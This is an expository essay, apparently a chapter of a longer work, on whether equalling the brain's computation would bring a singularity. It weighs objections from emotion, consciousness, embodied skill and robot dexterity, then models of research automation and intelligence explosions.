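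Lunceford compared a robot having emotions to a person doing floating-point arithmetic, on the grounds that neither was designed for the task. The comparison works against him, because a person who multiplies two numbers on paper is slow but still multiplies them. If emotion were like arithmetic, a machine might have it inefficiently, and the problem would be how much computing it took. To show that machines can't have emotions at all, he needs a reason why feeling differs from calculation. Hormones are such a reason only if nothing else can do what they do.

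Kurzweil replied to such critics that emotional intelligence is one of the things a brain does, so a machine that had learned the brain's methods would have it too. He also held that systems become more capable of "higher emotions such as love" as they evolve and grow more complex. This second claim is much harder to accept, because if Lunceford is right about why love evolved, complexity alone would not produce it. Skill at recognising and handling other people's emotions is separate from feeling love, and researchers can test it.

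### Tests of emotional intelligence

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave six language models five standard emotional intelligence tests. The questions describe a situation and ask, for example, what someone in it probably feels or how best to respond. The models, which included ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in the studies that originally validated the tests. The researchers then had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for each test and tried the old and new versions on 467 people, who found them about equally difficult.

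*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025) tested models over whole conversations. A language model played a person who needed support and updated a score for that person's mood after each reply from the model being tested. Across 100 scenarios, the leading models scored up to four times as high as older ones. Because the person was simulated, the scores don't show how a real person would have felt.

Results like these count against the idea that a machine without a body cannot understand feelings well enough to deal with people. They don't show whether it will act on what it understands. Damasio's patients kept their knowledge of social life and could use it in the laboratory, but made ruinous choices outside it. A machine could score high on a written test and still fail in the same way. Finding out would take trials in which a system interacts with the same people for months, faces conflicts of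 interest and has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions.

The tests also can't show whether the models feel anything, which may be the only question that matters to someone who wants a companion to love them back.

### Consciousness as a condition

The physicist Robert Logan argued that consciousness is essential to the singularity. In *Can Computers Become Conscious, an Essential Condition for the Singularity?* (2017), he started from the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to see red or be in pain, and access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action.

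Logan ruled out phenomenal consciousness in computers because they have no nervous system and no integrated set of senses. He argued that they also lack access consciousness, because being aware of one's thoughts means listening to one's inner speech, which requires language. Language, in his account, requires a wish to communicate, which grows out of social needs and so out of emotion. Emotion requires a living body, which a computer doesn't have. He concluded that an intelligence that is not conscious of its own mental processes could never compete with the human mind.

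Language models are a counterexample to the step in this chain from language to the wish to communicate. They learned to use language by predicting text, without first having a social life. Many now write long working notes before they answer and use them in their reasoning, which comes close to Block's description of access consciousness. Whether they are conscious in any richer sense is disputed. If they are not, then unconscious systems have proved major theorems, and Logan's conclusion is false at least for mathematics. He presented it only as a belief, and recalled that someone had once supposedly proved that heavier-than-air flight was impossible.

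A more careful objection is that a machine could match human abilities without being conscious. On some theories, consciousness depends on how a system's parts physically act on one another, and what the system computes is irrelevant. The best known is the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch have argued that a conventional computer running a perfect simulation of a brain would have hardly any consciousness, because its circuits lack the brain's dense feedback. The philosopher John Searle argued more simply that simulating a brain need not produce consciousness, just as simulating a storm doesn't get anyone wet.

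Functionalists reply that a mind consists in what its parts do, whatever they are made of. Chalmers supports a version of this with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour stays the same throughout, including what they say about their experience. If the experience faded along the way, they would still sincerely describe vivid colours while seeing almost none, even though their reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds this hard to believe and concludes that the experience would probably remain. Tononi and Koch can accept that such fading sounds strange and still hold that it would happen.

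Functionalism helps the forecaster little, even if it is true. Chalmers's chips reproduce the organisation of a particular brain, but a data centre that performs as many operations per second may be doing something quite different, such as predicting the weather. Neither theory therefore implies that machines become conscious at the crossing date, so the count is the wrong measure for anyone who defines the singularity as the arrival of conscious machines.

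Most forecasters define the singularity by its effects, which depend on how machines behave. A proof is valid whether or not the prover felt anything, and an employer can replace a worker with a machine that has no inner life. Consciousness affects the forecast only if machines need it to do something, as Logan thought. If they do, people should be able to find tasks at which unconscious machines always fail, but machines have not always failed at the tasks Logan relied on.

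Whether machines are conscious doesn't affect the date of the singularity, but it matters a great deal to whether the change is a good one. If machines took over most of what people do and felt nothing, many people would think the world had lost something, and it would be worse if the machines suffered.

### What a person has learned

"Experience" also means what people learn over the years from practice and its results. Operations per second measure only how fast a brain computes, so the estimate of human capacity leaves this learning out. An experienced surgeon's brain computes no faster than a medical student's. A two-year-old's cortex has more densely packed synapses than an adult's, so a count of synapses could even be higher for the toddler.

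The machine counterpart of experience is training data, and machines are far ahead by volume. Thompson's figure for how much each person speaks and writes is 16,000 words a day. If a person takes in the same amount, that makes about 310 million tokens in 40 years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 50,000 times as much. Cotra's lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain does while growing up, but not what the person encounters during those years.

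The two kinds of experience differ in content as well as volume. People write down only part of what they learn at work. A manager may remember which complaints turned out to be serious, and a doctor may recognise a patient who is about to get worse, without ever recording what they know. People also learn from the results of their own decisions, whereas text mostly describes what other people did.

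Models also differ from people in that developers usually stop changing a model's internal numbers once training ends. The model can still keep notes or look up records, but it does not gain experience on the job as an employee does unless somebody trains it again.

Kurzweil had a good answer to the objection about experience. People pass on skills slowly, through language and practice, but a machine can copy what another machine has learned. If a thousand copies of a system each work for a year and developers train the next version on all the copies' records, that version starts with a thousand years of experience.

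In some fields machines can also produce experience from computation alone. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, without using any human games. A person playing eight games a day would need almost 1,700 years to play that many. This works because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly and determine at once who has won. Software can similarly check a proof or test a program within minutes, and mathematics and programming are among the fields in which AI has advanced fastest.

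Running many copies of a system to gain experience faster works much less well where results take years to appear. A million copies of a medical system could treat a million patients this year, but they would still have to wait ten years to learn how those patients were doing ten years later. Old records would help only if somebody had measured the right things and the treatment was not new. The same is true of raising children, running institutions and judging whom to trust.

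The objection that operations are the wrong measure is correct for work of this kind, because extra computation cannot make ten years pass sooner. Lowering s, the useful work that software gets from each operation, would not solve the problem. The formula would give a later date, but it would still assume that extra computation could make up for missing experience. If a singularity requires machines to match people in such work, its date depends partly on when they began to collect the experience and how long the results take to arrive, and the count includes neither.

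## Whether the count leaves out knowledge held in the body

People can light a match easily, but nobody could write down everything they know about how to do it. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she takes four times as long. She repeatedly fails to pick a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn the match the right way round.

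She could easily tell someone to take out a match, hold it near the end and draw its head along the strip, but she probably couldn't say how hard she squeezes or how she knows the match is about to slip. Nerve endings in her fingertips pick up the faint vibrations of an object starting to slide, and sensors in her muscles and tendons register force. The objects help too. The strip pushes back on the match, so she can feel how hard she is pressing. With numb fingers, she managed to pick up a match only after straightening the ones in the box.

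The anaesthetic did not affect her brain, so its computing capacity was the same in both videos. One woman doing one task is a small sample, but no one could have predicted the difference between the videos from a count of her brain's operations per second.

### Skills that people cannot put into words

In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote that there are things "we know but cannot tell". A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or quite the wrong idea, and still ride well. Polanyi explained that people attend to a whole performance while relying on parts they don't attend to. A blind man who has learned to use a stick relies on its jerks against his hand, but he attends to the objects at its tip and feels the jerks as contact with them. Concentrating on the parts spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the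 ball.

Polanyi accepted that scientists can film a cyclist and identify some of her movements, but he argued that a learner who has practised each movement must still discover how to combine them. He thought that diagnosing patients and recognising faces depended on the same kind of knowledge. The British police of his day built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but used the picture as only one clue among others.

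Polanyi's argument shows why programmers struggle to write a skill down as rules, but a machine that learns from examples doesn't need those rules. Phones, for example, now recognise their owners' faces without a written description of them.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the stronger claim that human skill does not consist of following rules, even unconsciously. Physicists can describe a moving hand with equations, but the person moving it need not solve them. In his example, someone waves a hand about at random, happens to touch something, and then does it again on purpose. Learning to feel silk means learning how to move the hand across it and what to expect. Before that, touching it produces only confused sensations.

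*Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) describes how people acquire such skills, using driving as one example. A novice follows rules, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver leaving a motorway works out whether the car is going too fast and then what to do about it. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is going too fast but still has to choose between braking and easing off the accelerator. An expert slows down by the right amount without deliberating.

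Much of this fits modern AI better than it fitted the rule-based programs of 1972. Repeating whatever worked is close to reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and favours those that succeed. Dreyfus wrote in 2002 that artificial neural networks gave a plausible account of how past experience could guide action without stored rules. But he thought a network without a body was very unlikely to classify situations as people do. Any two things are alike in countless ways, and in his view people notice the same likenesses largely because they have similar bodies and needs.

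Later evidence counts against this last claim. In 1972 he called further progress in speech recognition unlikely because he thought recognizing speech required a body. Computers without bodies now transcribe speech and label photographs, and Brooks conceded that language models succeeded without the experience of the physical world researchers had expected them to need. One explanation is that people with bodies wrote the text, so it already reflects the similarities that matter to people. In that case, the training data would depend on human bodies, but the machine would not need a body of its own.

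Driving is another kind of counterexample. Sexton (2025), in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, noted that Waymo's driverless taxis operated in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. People still monitor such cars remotely and occasionally send them instructions. But the cars do most of the driving, a skill Dreyfus used to illustrate human expertise, even though they have wheels instead of legs and sensors that people lack.

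### What extra processing cannot replace

The technical form of the objection is that if the body and its surroundings contribute to an ability, counting the brain's operations doesn't measure the whole ability. This applies whether or not people can put what they know into words. Engineers have built two-legged mechanisms that walk down a gentle slope with no motor, battery or computer, because gravity and the shape of the legs produce the steps. Human legs work partly this way. Their tendons also store energy from one step and return it in the next, so the brain has less to control.

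Computation can replace some of this. Most humanoid robots have stiff legs and use force sensors, software and powerful motors to stay upright. A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from Agility Robotics, reported that its robots once had fibreglass springs but that software and motors could now imitate the springiness. Brooks objected that powerful motors make a falling robot dangerous, because its legs can lash out. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and needs at least eight times the energy for the same movements. He advised people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot.

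Missing sensors are harder to replace. Let X be the exact state of the match, including whether it is slipping, let Y be the readings from a robot's sensors, and let Z be anything a computer works out from those readings. Information theory gives a limit, called the data processing inequality:

**I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)**

Here I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. A faster computer can extract more information from the readings, but it can't recover what the sensors never picked up. A different sensor might supply the same information, such as a camera that sees the match move. With silk, the information doesn't exist until the hand strokes the cloth, so a robot also needs a finger that can make the right movement.

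This problem barely changes the estimate of human computation. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure. If each sent 100 signals a second and each signal took 1,000 operations to process, two hands would need about 3.4 × 10^9 operations per second. A single H100 can do roughly 300,000 times that. The objection is therefore about sensors rather than the amount of computing, since a robot hand without those receptors would still be numb with a thousand times as many processors.

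Robot hands are also mechanically limited. Brooks wrote that nobody had built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work, and that the usual robot hand was still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Manufacturers also can't expect prices to fall as they have for computing. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted Brooks's estimate that machines that lift real loads might be four times larger than necessary, so their price might fall to a quarter of what it is. At the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips, the price of computing falls that much in less than three and a half years, and can then fall by the same factor again.

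### Moravec's paradox

Moravec, whose estimate of the brain's computing capacity started from the retina, knew that perception and movement were hard for machines. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that when researchers connected cameras and arms to computers in the early 1970s, the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, while programs that only reasoned did about as well as college freshmen. He concluded that "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". Others later named this Moravec's paradox.

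He explained it by evolution. Human ancestors had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain had become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people were not very good at it. He estimated that an average computer in 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow fields such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

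Moravec's whole-brain estimate includes the brain's share of bodily skill, and it implies that machines could match people at reasoning with far less computation than the whole brain performs. In 1998 he compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was in the lowlands and theorem proving in the foothills, while locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within fifty years. AI systems have since proved major theorems while robots still struggle to handle ordinary objects, which matches the order he described.

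Moravec's dates for robots were much too early. In 1991 he expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, and thought owners might have them clean bathrooms or cook gourmet meals. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he argued that engineers could already build adequate bodies but still lacked the artificial mind. He predicted small robot vacuum cleaners, which Brooks's company iRobot began to sell as the Roomba in 2002. He also predicted that by about 2010 a human-sized robot with 5,000 MIPS of computing power could do almost any simple chore. No such robot exists yet, although an H100 is about 200,000 times as fast as the computer he specified.

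Either inadequate software or inadequate bodies could explain this failure. One way to test which is to have a person control the robot, so that it is guided by human intelligence. Brooks cited his colleague Benjie Holson, who found that people controlling robots remotely could do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them, could not feel what the robots touched, and seemed to manage a precision of one to three centimetres. This is enough to fold a towel but not to light a match. Human intelligence did not make these robots dexterous, so better software alone would probably not be enough for delicate work. However, some of the clumsiness came from the remote controls, and a program connected directly to good sensors would not have that handicap.

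### Getting practice by simulation or from robots

Computation can supply some of the practice, as it did when AlphaGo Zero played Go against itself. In 1991 Moravec imagined a robot rehearsing beef Stroganoff in a simulated kitchen and learning each time its simulated elbow hit a cabinet. In 2019 OpenAI used simulation to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. The hand's control network had about 13,000 years of simulated practice, in which details such as the size of the cube kept changing so that it would learn to adapt. The real hand succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts when the cube needed 15 turns and 20 per cent when it needed 26. Cameras tracked the hand from outside, and sensors in the cube measured the positions of its faces.

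Practice in simulation is only useful if the simulated objects behave like real ones. Rigid plastic is relatively easy to simulate. But Holson's proposed tests for humanoids include wiping peanut butter off their own hands and hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. To simulate these tasks, a programmer has to model how sticky paste spreads or how cloth folds, and the robot could learn movements that fail outside the simulation because of small errors in the model.

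Companies can also record people at work. According to press reports that Brooks quoted, Tesla trains its humanoid robot, Optimus, on videos of workers doing chores while wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras. Another company, Figure, also planned to train its robots on first-person video. Brooks argued that such recordings omit the forces and sensations that guide a human hand. Speech, images and text were easier to learn from because people had spent a century or more building ways to record and transmit them, but nobody has built an equivalent for touch. His argument is strongest as a point about missing data, which new equipment could supply. For example, a group at MIT has built a glove-like device that lets a person move a robot hand and feel some of the resistance while touch sensors on the robot record the contact.

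Robots could collect the data themselves, but they may need a very large amount. A person is awake for roughly 230,000 hours in 40 years. If robots needed nearly 50,000 times as much practice, the same multiple as for Llama 3's training text, they would need about 12 billion hours. Working 20 hours a day, ten thousand robots would take 160 years to collect that much, and a million robots would take a year and seven months. The multiple might be much smaller for robots that first learn from video and simulation. But the estimate shows why the number of robots in use could matter more than the number of chips.

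### Robots in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Sexton listed basic cleaning, putting away groceries and some cooking among the tasks that companies' robots could do. Separate robotic arms had threaded needles and cracked eggs, and Boston Dynamics' humanoid could turn cartwheels. These examples show that the movements are possible, but not how often a robot succeeds in an unfamiliar home, where each odd situation is rare but together they are common enough to cause regular failures.

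Brooks predicted in September 2025 that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasted this with a remark in March by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the problem was only a few years from a solution. Both men have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips for robots, and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had trouble raising money from investors who expect humanoids to take over. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that investors were still putting billions of dollars into humanoids in February 2026.

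A result from November 2025 counts against part of Brooks's argument. The company Physical Intelligence trained its π*0.6 system on demonstrations, then let it practise on real robots while people corrected its mistakes. The robots had simple two-fingered grippers and no sense of touch, so they relied on cameras and the positions of their joints. They folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso, in one case for 13 hours. The practice more than doubled the jobs completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures. The final system succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on most tasks.

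Robots can therefore do some useful handling without a rich sense of touch, but these robots were not humanoids, and they had to practice each task separately. A commenter pointed out to Brooks that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her movements look quite different from other people's, and that she could not do many of the factory and nursing jobs that humanoid companies want to automate.

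The success rate is also far from what buyers have demanded. Moravec reported that customers rejected mobile robots that made a mistake after a month of perfect work, and wanted at least six months between mistakes. For a robot that does 100 jobs a day, that means failing about once in 18,000 attempts. At a 90 per cent success rate, the same robot would fail ten times a day, and its makers would have to halve the failure rate about eleven times to meet the standard. Some buyers will accept less reliability if the mistakes are minor, such as spilling coffee rather than falling down the stairs.

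### A lag or a permanent limit

This evidence supports a lag between cognitive and physical abilities much better than it supports a permanent limit. Even Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent with a body, if its parts were enough like a human being's. He doubted the forecast by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, that machines would match the flexibility of the human brain long before that of human senses, hands and legs, because he believed abstract thought might depend on bodily skill. Simon was far too optimistic about how soon machines would do all human work, but cognitive abilities have come first, as he predicted.

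People can shorten the lag by changing the work to suit the machines. Brooks described how companies that ship goods adopted soft packages that suction cups can grip, so their robots did not need fingers. He expects plenty of robots within fifteen years, many with wheels, simple grippers and sensors unlike human ones. An AI system can also have people do physical work, for example by designing an experiment and telling a technician what to mix. Much office work needs no robot, although physical bottlenecks may still slow the overall economy.

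The length of the lag matters most to forecasters who require machines to match people at everything. Sexton noted that some researchers consider a body necessary for artificial general intelligence, which would delay the singularity until robots can move and handle things as well as people. Faster growth in chip production would not by itself make robots more dexterous. If Brooks is right, even minimally dexterous humanoids will not be profitable before late 2035, more than three years after the mid-2032 date for aggregate parity.

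## Whether equal computation would transform society

People who expect society to change once machine computation equals human computation usually argue that machines would remove a limit on the supply of skilled labor.

Raising and training a scientist takes more than twenty years. Once a computer program can do the same work, its owner can run copies of it on as many chips as they can buy. The amount of research, and of any other mental work that programs had learned, would then no longer depend on the number of people. Some of the research would go into better chips and software, which would let companies run still more copies.

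### Solomonoff's milestones

The AI pioneer Solomonoff (1985) quantified this argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He compared machines with the few thousand scientists and engineers who were advancing computer science, rather than with everyone alive.

He listed seven milestones, from A to G. The first was the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field. Then came a general theory of problem solving, a machine that could usefully improve itself, and a machine that could read almost any English text and use what it had read. The last three concern capacity:

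- Milestone E is a machine that solves problems about as well as a person in the fields it was designed for, such as mathematics and science.
- Milestone F is a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community.
- Milestone G is a machine with many times that capacity.

Solomonoff thought the general theory was the main bottleneck and might take one to fifty years to develop. He expected a human-level machine perhaps ten to fifteen years after that, and ten thousand copies of it about ten years later.

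To estimate what would happen next, he let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with c = 1 when it is all human. He let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. R is yearly spending on machines, measured so that R = 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. Then

**dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac**

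Spending adds machine scientists, and more scientists make the price of computing fall faster. He chose A so that human scientists alone would halve the price every four years. Together the equations give

**dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R**

Because growth depends on the square of c, the community becomes infinitely large at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff assumed spending of $10 million a year at a time when machines equal to the whole community cost $100 million, so R = 0.1. The infinity then comes after about 11 years:

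| Years from the start | Community, relative to the human scientists | Time for the price of computing to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 2 years |
| 9.8 | 10 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 2 weeks |

Machines equal the human scientists when c reaches 2, about halfway through. Growth is already speeding up by then and doesn't jump at that point.

Solomonoff thought the infinity meant that his equations would fail before reaching it. He still thought the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. To illustrate this, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and digital computers all arriving in one year.

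Sandberg pointed out that the model assumes computers add little to the community before the starting date. It also assumes that twice as many scientists always cut the price twice as fast, however much they have already discovered. The model's infinity depends on this second assumption, and much of the later debate is about whether it holds.

Solomonoff's price forecast looks accurate because two large errors cancelled out. He guessed that hardware equal to a brain cost $10 million in 1985, and his four-year halving time implied $10,000 by 2025. At the end of 2025, 10^15 FLOP/s of AI chips, Carlsmith's best guess for a brain, cost about $11,000. But in 1985, $10 million bought a supercomputer that did roughly 10^9 operations per second, a millionth of Carlsmith's figure. Computing per dollar then doubled about every 16 months, much faster than Solomonoff assumed.

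### Why parity could be a turning point

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument using growth rates from current AI. Forethought, which researches how the world might handle very advanced AI, estimated that the computing available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year and that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance was falling about tenfold. Together these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.

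The table shows how this would change total research effort, with human effort held constant at 100. For comparison, the last two columns assume that the amount of computing grows but the models still need as much of it to run.

| Year | AI effort, growing 25-fold | Total | AI effort, growing 2.5-fold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years before parity | 0.2 | 100.2 | 16 | 116 |
| 1 year before | 4 | 104 | 40 | 140 |
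| Parity | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 year after | 2,500 | 2,600 | 250 | 350 |
| 2 years after | 62,500 | 62,600 | 625 | 725 |

At the faster rate, machines add only 4 per cent to the world's research one year before parity but do nearly all of it one year after. This is the strongest argument for treating parity as a turning point. At the slower rate, the change takes several years and would be hard to date.

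Fast growth also makes the choice of threshold less important. At 25-fold a year, AI effort would rise from a tenth of human effort to ten times human effort in 17 months, so forecasters who chose different thresholds in that range would give nearly the same date. At 2.5-fold a year, the same rise would take five years.

However, this is parity in research rather than in operations per second, and the two dates could be years apart.

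Forethought calculated that a century of technological progress in ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. It raised the requirement for AI research effort to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In its conservative scenario, developers can no longer make training runs larger, and after parity, AI research effort grows only fivefold each year. That is still about ten-million-fold in a decade, roughly a thousand times the raised requirement.

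### Whether discoveries get harder too fast

The philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. People catch the easy ones first, and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from who is working on it.

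The reply is that AI researchers might multiply faster than discoveries get harder. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example with a fixed amount of hardware. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing. Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month, and so on, and the total never exceeds eight months. Efficiency would become infinite by then, although physical limits would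 prevent this in practice.

Economists summarise the difference with a number called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling takes

**2^(1/r − 1)**

times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Forethought's best guess was 0.5 to 2 with hardware held fixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from the history of three areas of AI research. At 1.2 each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the last, and at 1.9 it takes 72 per cent as long. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

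Thorstad's main example from computing fits this reply better than it fits his own argument. He notes that semiconductor research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up Moore's law only by spending far more on research. But transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research increased eighteenfold, or only about four doublings, which gives an r of about 5. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated despite the diminishing returns.

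His point about how long such growth can last is stronger. An estimate of r from the past decade doesn't show that r will stay above 1 while AI improves by many orders of magnitude. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero at the physical limits, but expects those limits to be far away, partly because people learn with much less computation than AI models need.

Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. This evidence depends heavily on the scale, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds.

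A more serious weakness is that the estimates of r cover years when researchers had more and more chips, so some of the progress credited to people's ideas may have come from running larger experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do, but researchers can often predict a large model's behaviour from small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this.

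Training also takes time, often three months or more for a leading model. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that ever-faster growth would probably end once developers could no longer shorten each round of improvement. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of enlarging models, but they cannot reduce training time to zero.

Work that machines can't do could also limit the effect of equal computation. If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go ten times as fast. Making it a hundred times as fast would require cutting the human share to 1 per cent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that growth slows if that share shrinks too slowly, however productive machines become at everything else. *When Does Automating AI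 Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The two results are compatible, but there is still disagreement about how fast people will run out of tasks that only they can do.

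### What a society adds to its brains

These models add researchers together as a single quantity, but research depends on people who mostly could not do one another's jobs. A chemist who finds a promising drug relies on suppliers for the ingredients, reviewers to catch mistakes, doctors to run trials and a regulator to judge the results. If the trials were already full, doubling the thinking done by chemists would not double the number of useful drugs.

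An experiment on small groups seems to support this objection. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley et al., 2010) tested 699 people, in groups of two to five, on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others. The average intelligence of a group's members and the intelligence of its cleverest member only weakly predicted how well the group did across tasks. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from people's eyes and shared the conversation more evenly.

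Later work cast doubt on this. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Taking turns made no detectable difference. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the published data and found little support for a single factor of group intelligence. Woolley and others responded in 2021 with data from more than 5,000 people in 1,356 groups. They found that how well a group worked together mattered more than its members' skill. The dispute is unsettled, and small groups doing short tasks are a poor model of a civilisation in any case.

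The case from cultural evolution is stronger. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), argued that people owe their technology mainly to learning from one another, and illustrated this with two imaginary populations. In one, each person has a 1 in 10 chance of making a certain invention alone, but has only one friend to learn from. In the other, each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance and ten friends. Learning from a friend who has the invention works half the time. If i is the chance of inventing it alone, n is the number of friends and p is the share of people who end up with the invention, then

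**p = i + (1 − i)[1 − (1 − p/2)^n]**

In the sociable population, 99.9 per cent of members end up with the invention, compared with 18 per cent in the population of isolated geniuses, even though the sociable members are a hundred times less inventive. Someone comparing only the brainpower of the two populations would wrongly predict that the invention would be more common among the geniuses.

Some evidence from real societies supports this. Kline and Boyd (2010) compared ten Pacific island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. But Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argued that the wider archaeological and ethnographic record does not show this pattern.

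If Henrich is right, though, machines have an advantage. In his formula, a learner who tries to copy an invention from a friend succeeds only half the time. If copying always worked, everyone would eventually have the invention, even if each person had only one friend. AI systems can come close to this because a developer can copy a trained model exactly and any number of copies can read the same notes.

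Solomonoff had already made this point in an afterthought to his 1985 paper. He thought the parts of one large machine could share ideas in far more detail than scientists can through speech and writing, so multiplying a machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n. On that view, machines could match the scientific community's output with far less computation than all its members' brains combined, and a date estimated from the brains' total computation would be too late.

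### How much research can happen at once

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite. A company that doubles all its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by building a second identical factory. Research is different, because a second copy of a discovery is almost worthless. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress only if they can do different useful work at the same time and combine the results.

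Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to think of improvements, install them and test them, and the results of each round of tests would determine what to try next. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test more ideas at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

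In economists' standard models, adding researchers to a problem can bring diminishing returns, but enough researchers could still make technology advance at any speed. Trammell instead limits effective research by either the available researchers, chips and equipment or "parallelization technology", whichever is scarcer. Parallelization technology is his term for whatever helps people or machines divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents, which lets a single project use more computing.

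He describes three cases, which differ in how fast this technology improves. They are easiest to compare in Forethought's example, where each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last and doubles the number of AI researchers. Suppose the ceiling already limits how many of them can work usefully:

| Growth in usable researchers with each doubling of efficiency | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Result |
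|---|---|---|
| 2-fold, as fast as the researchers multiply | 75 per cent | Explosion within 8 months |
| 1.75-fold | 86 per cent | Explosion within 14 months |
| 1.5-fold | 100 per cent | A doubling every 2 months, with no explosion |

In the bottom row, the chips can run more and more AI researchers, but a growing share of them have nothing useful to do. Progress is still very fast, with efficiency growing 64-fold in a year, but it doesn't accelerate. Below 1.5-fold, progress would slow down.

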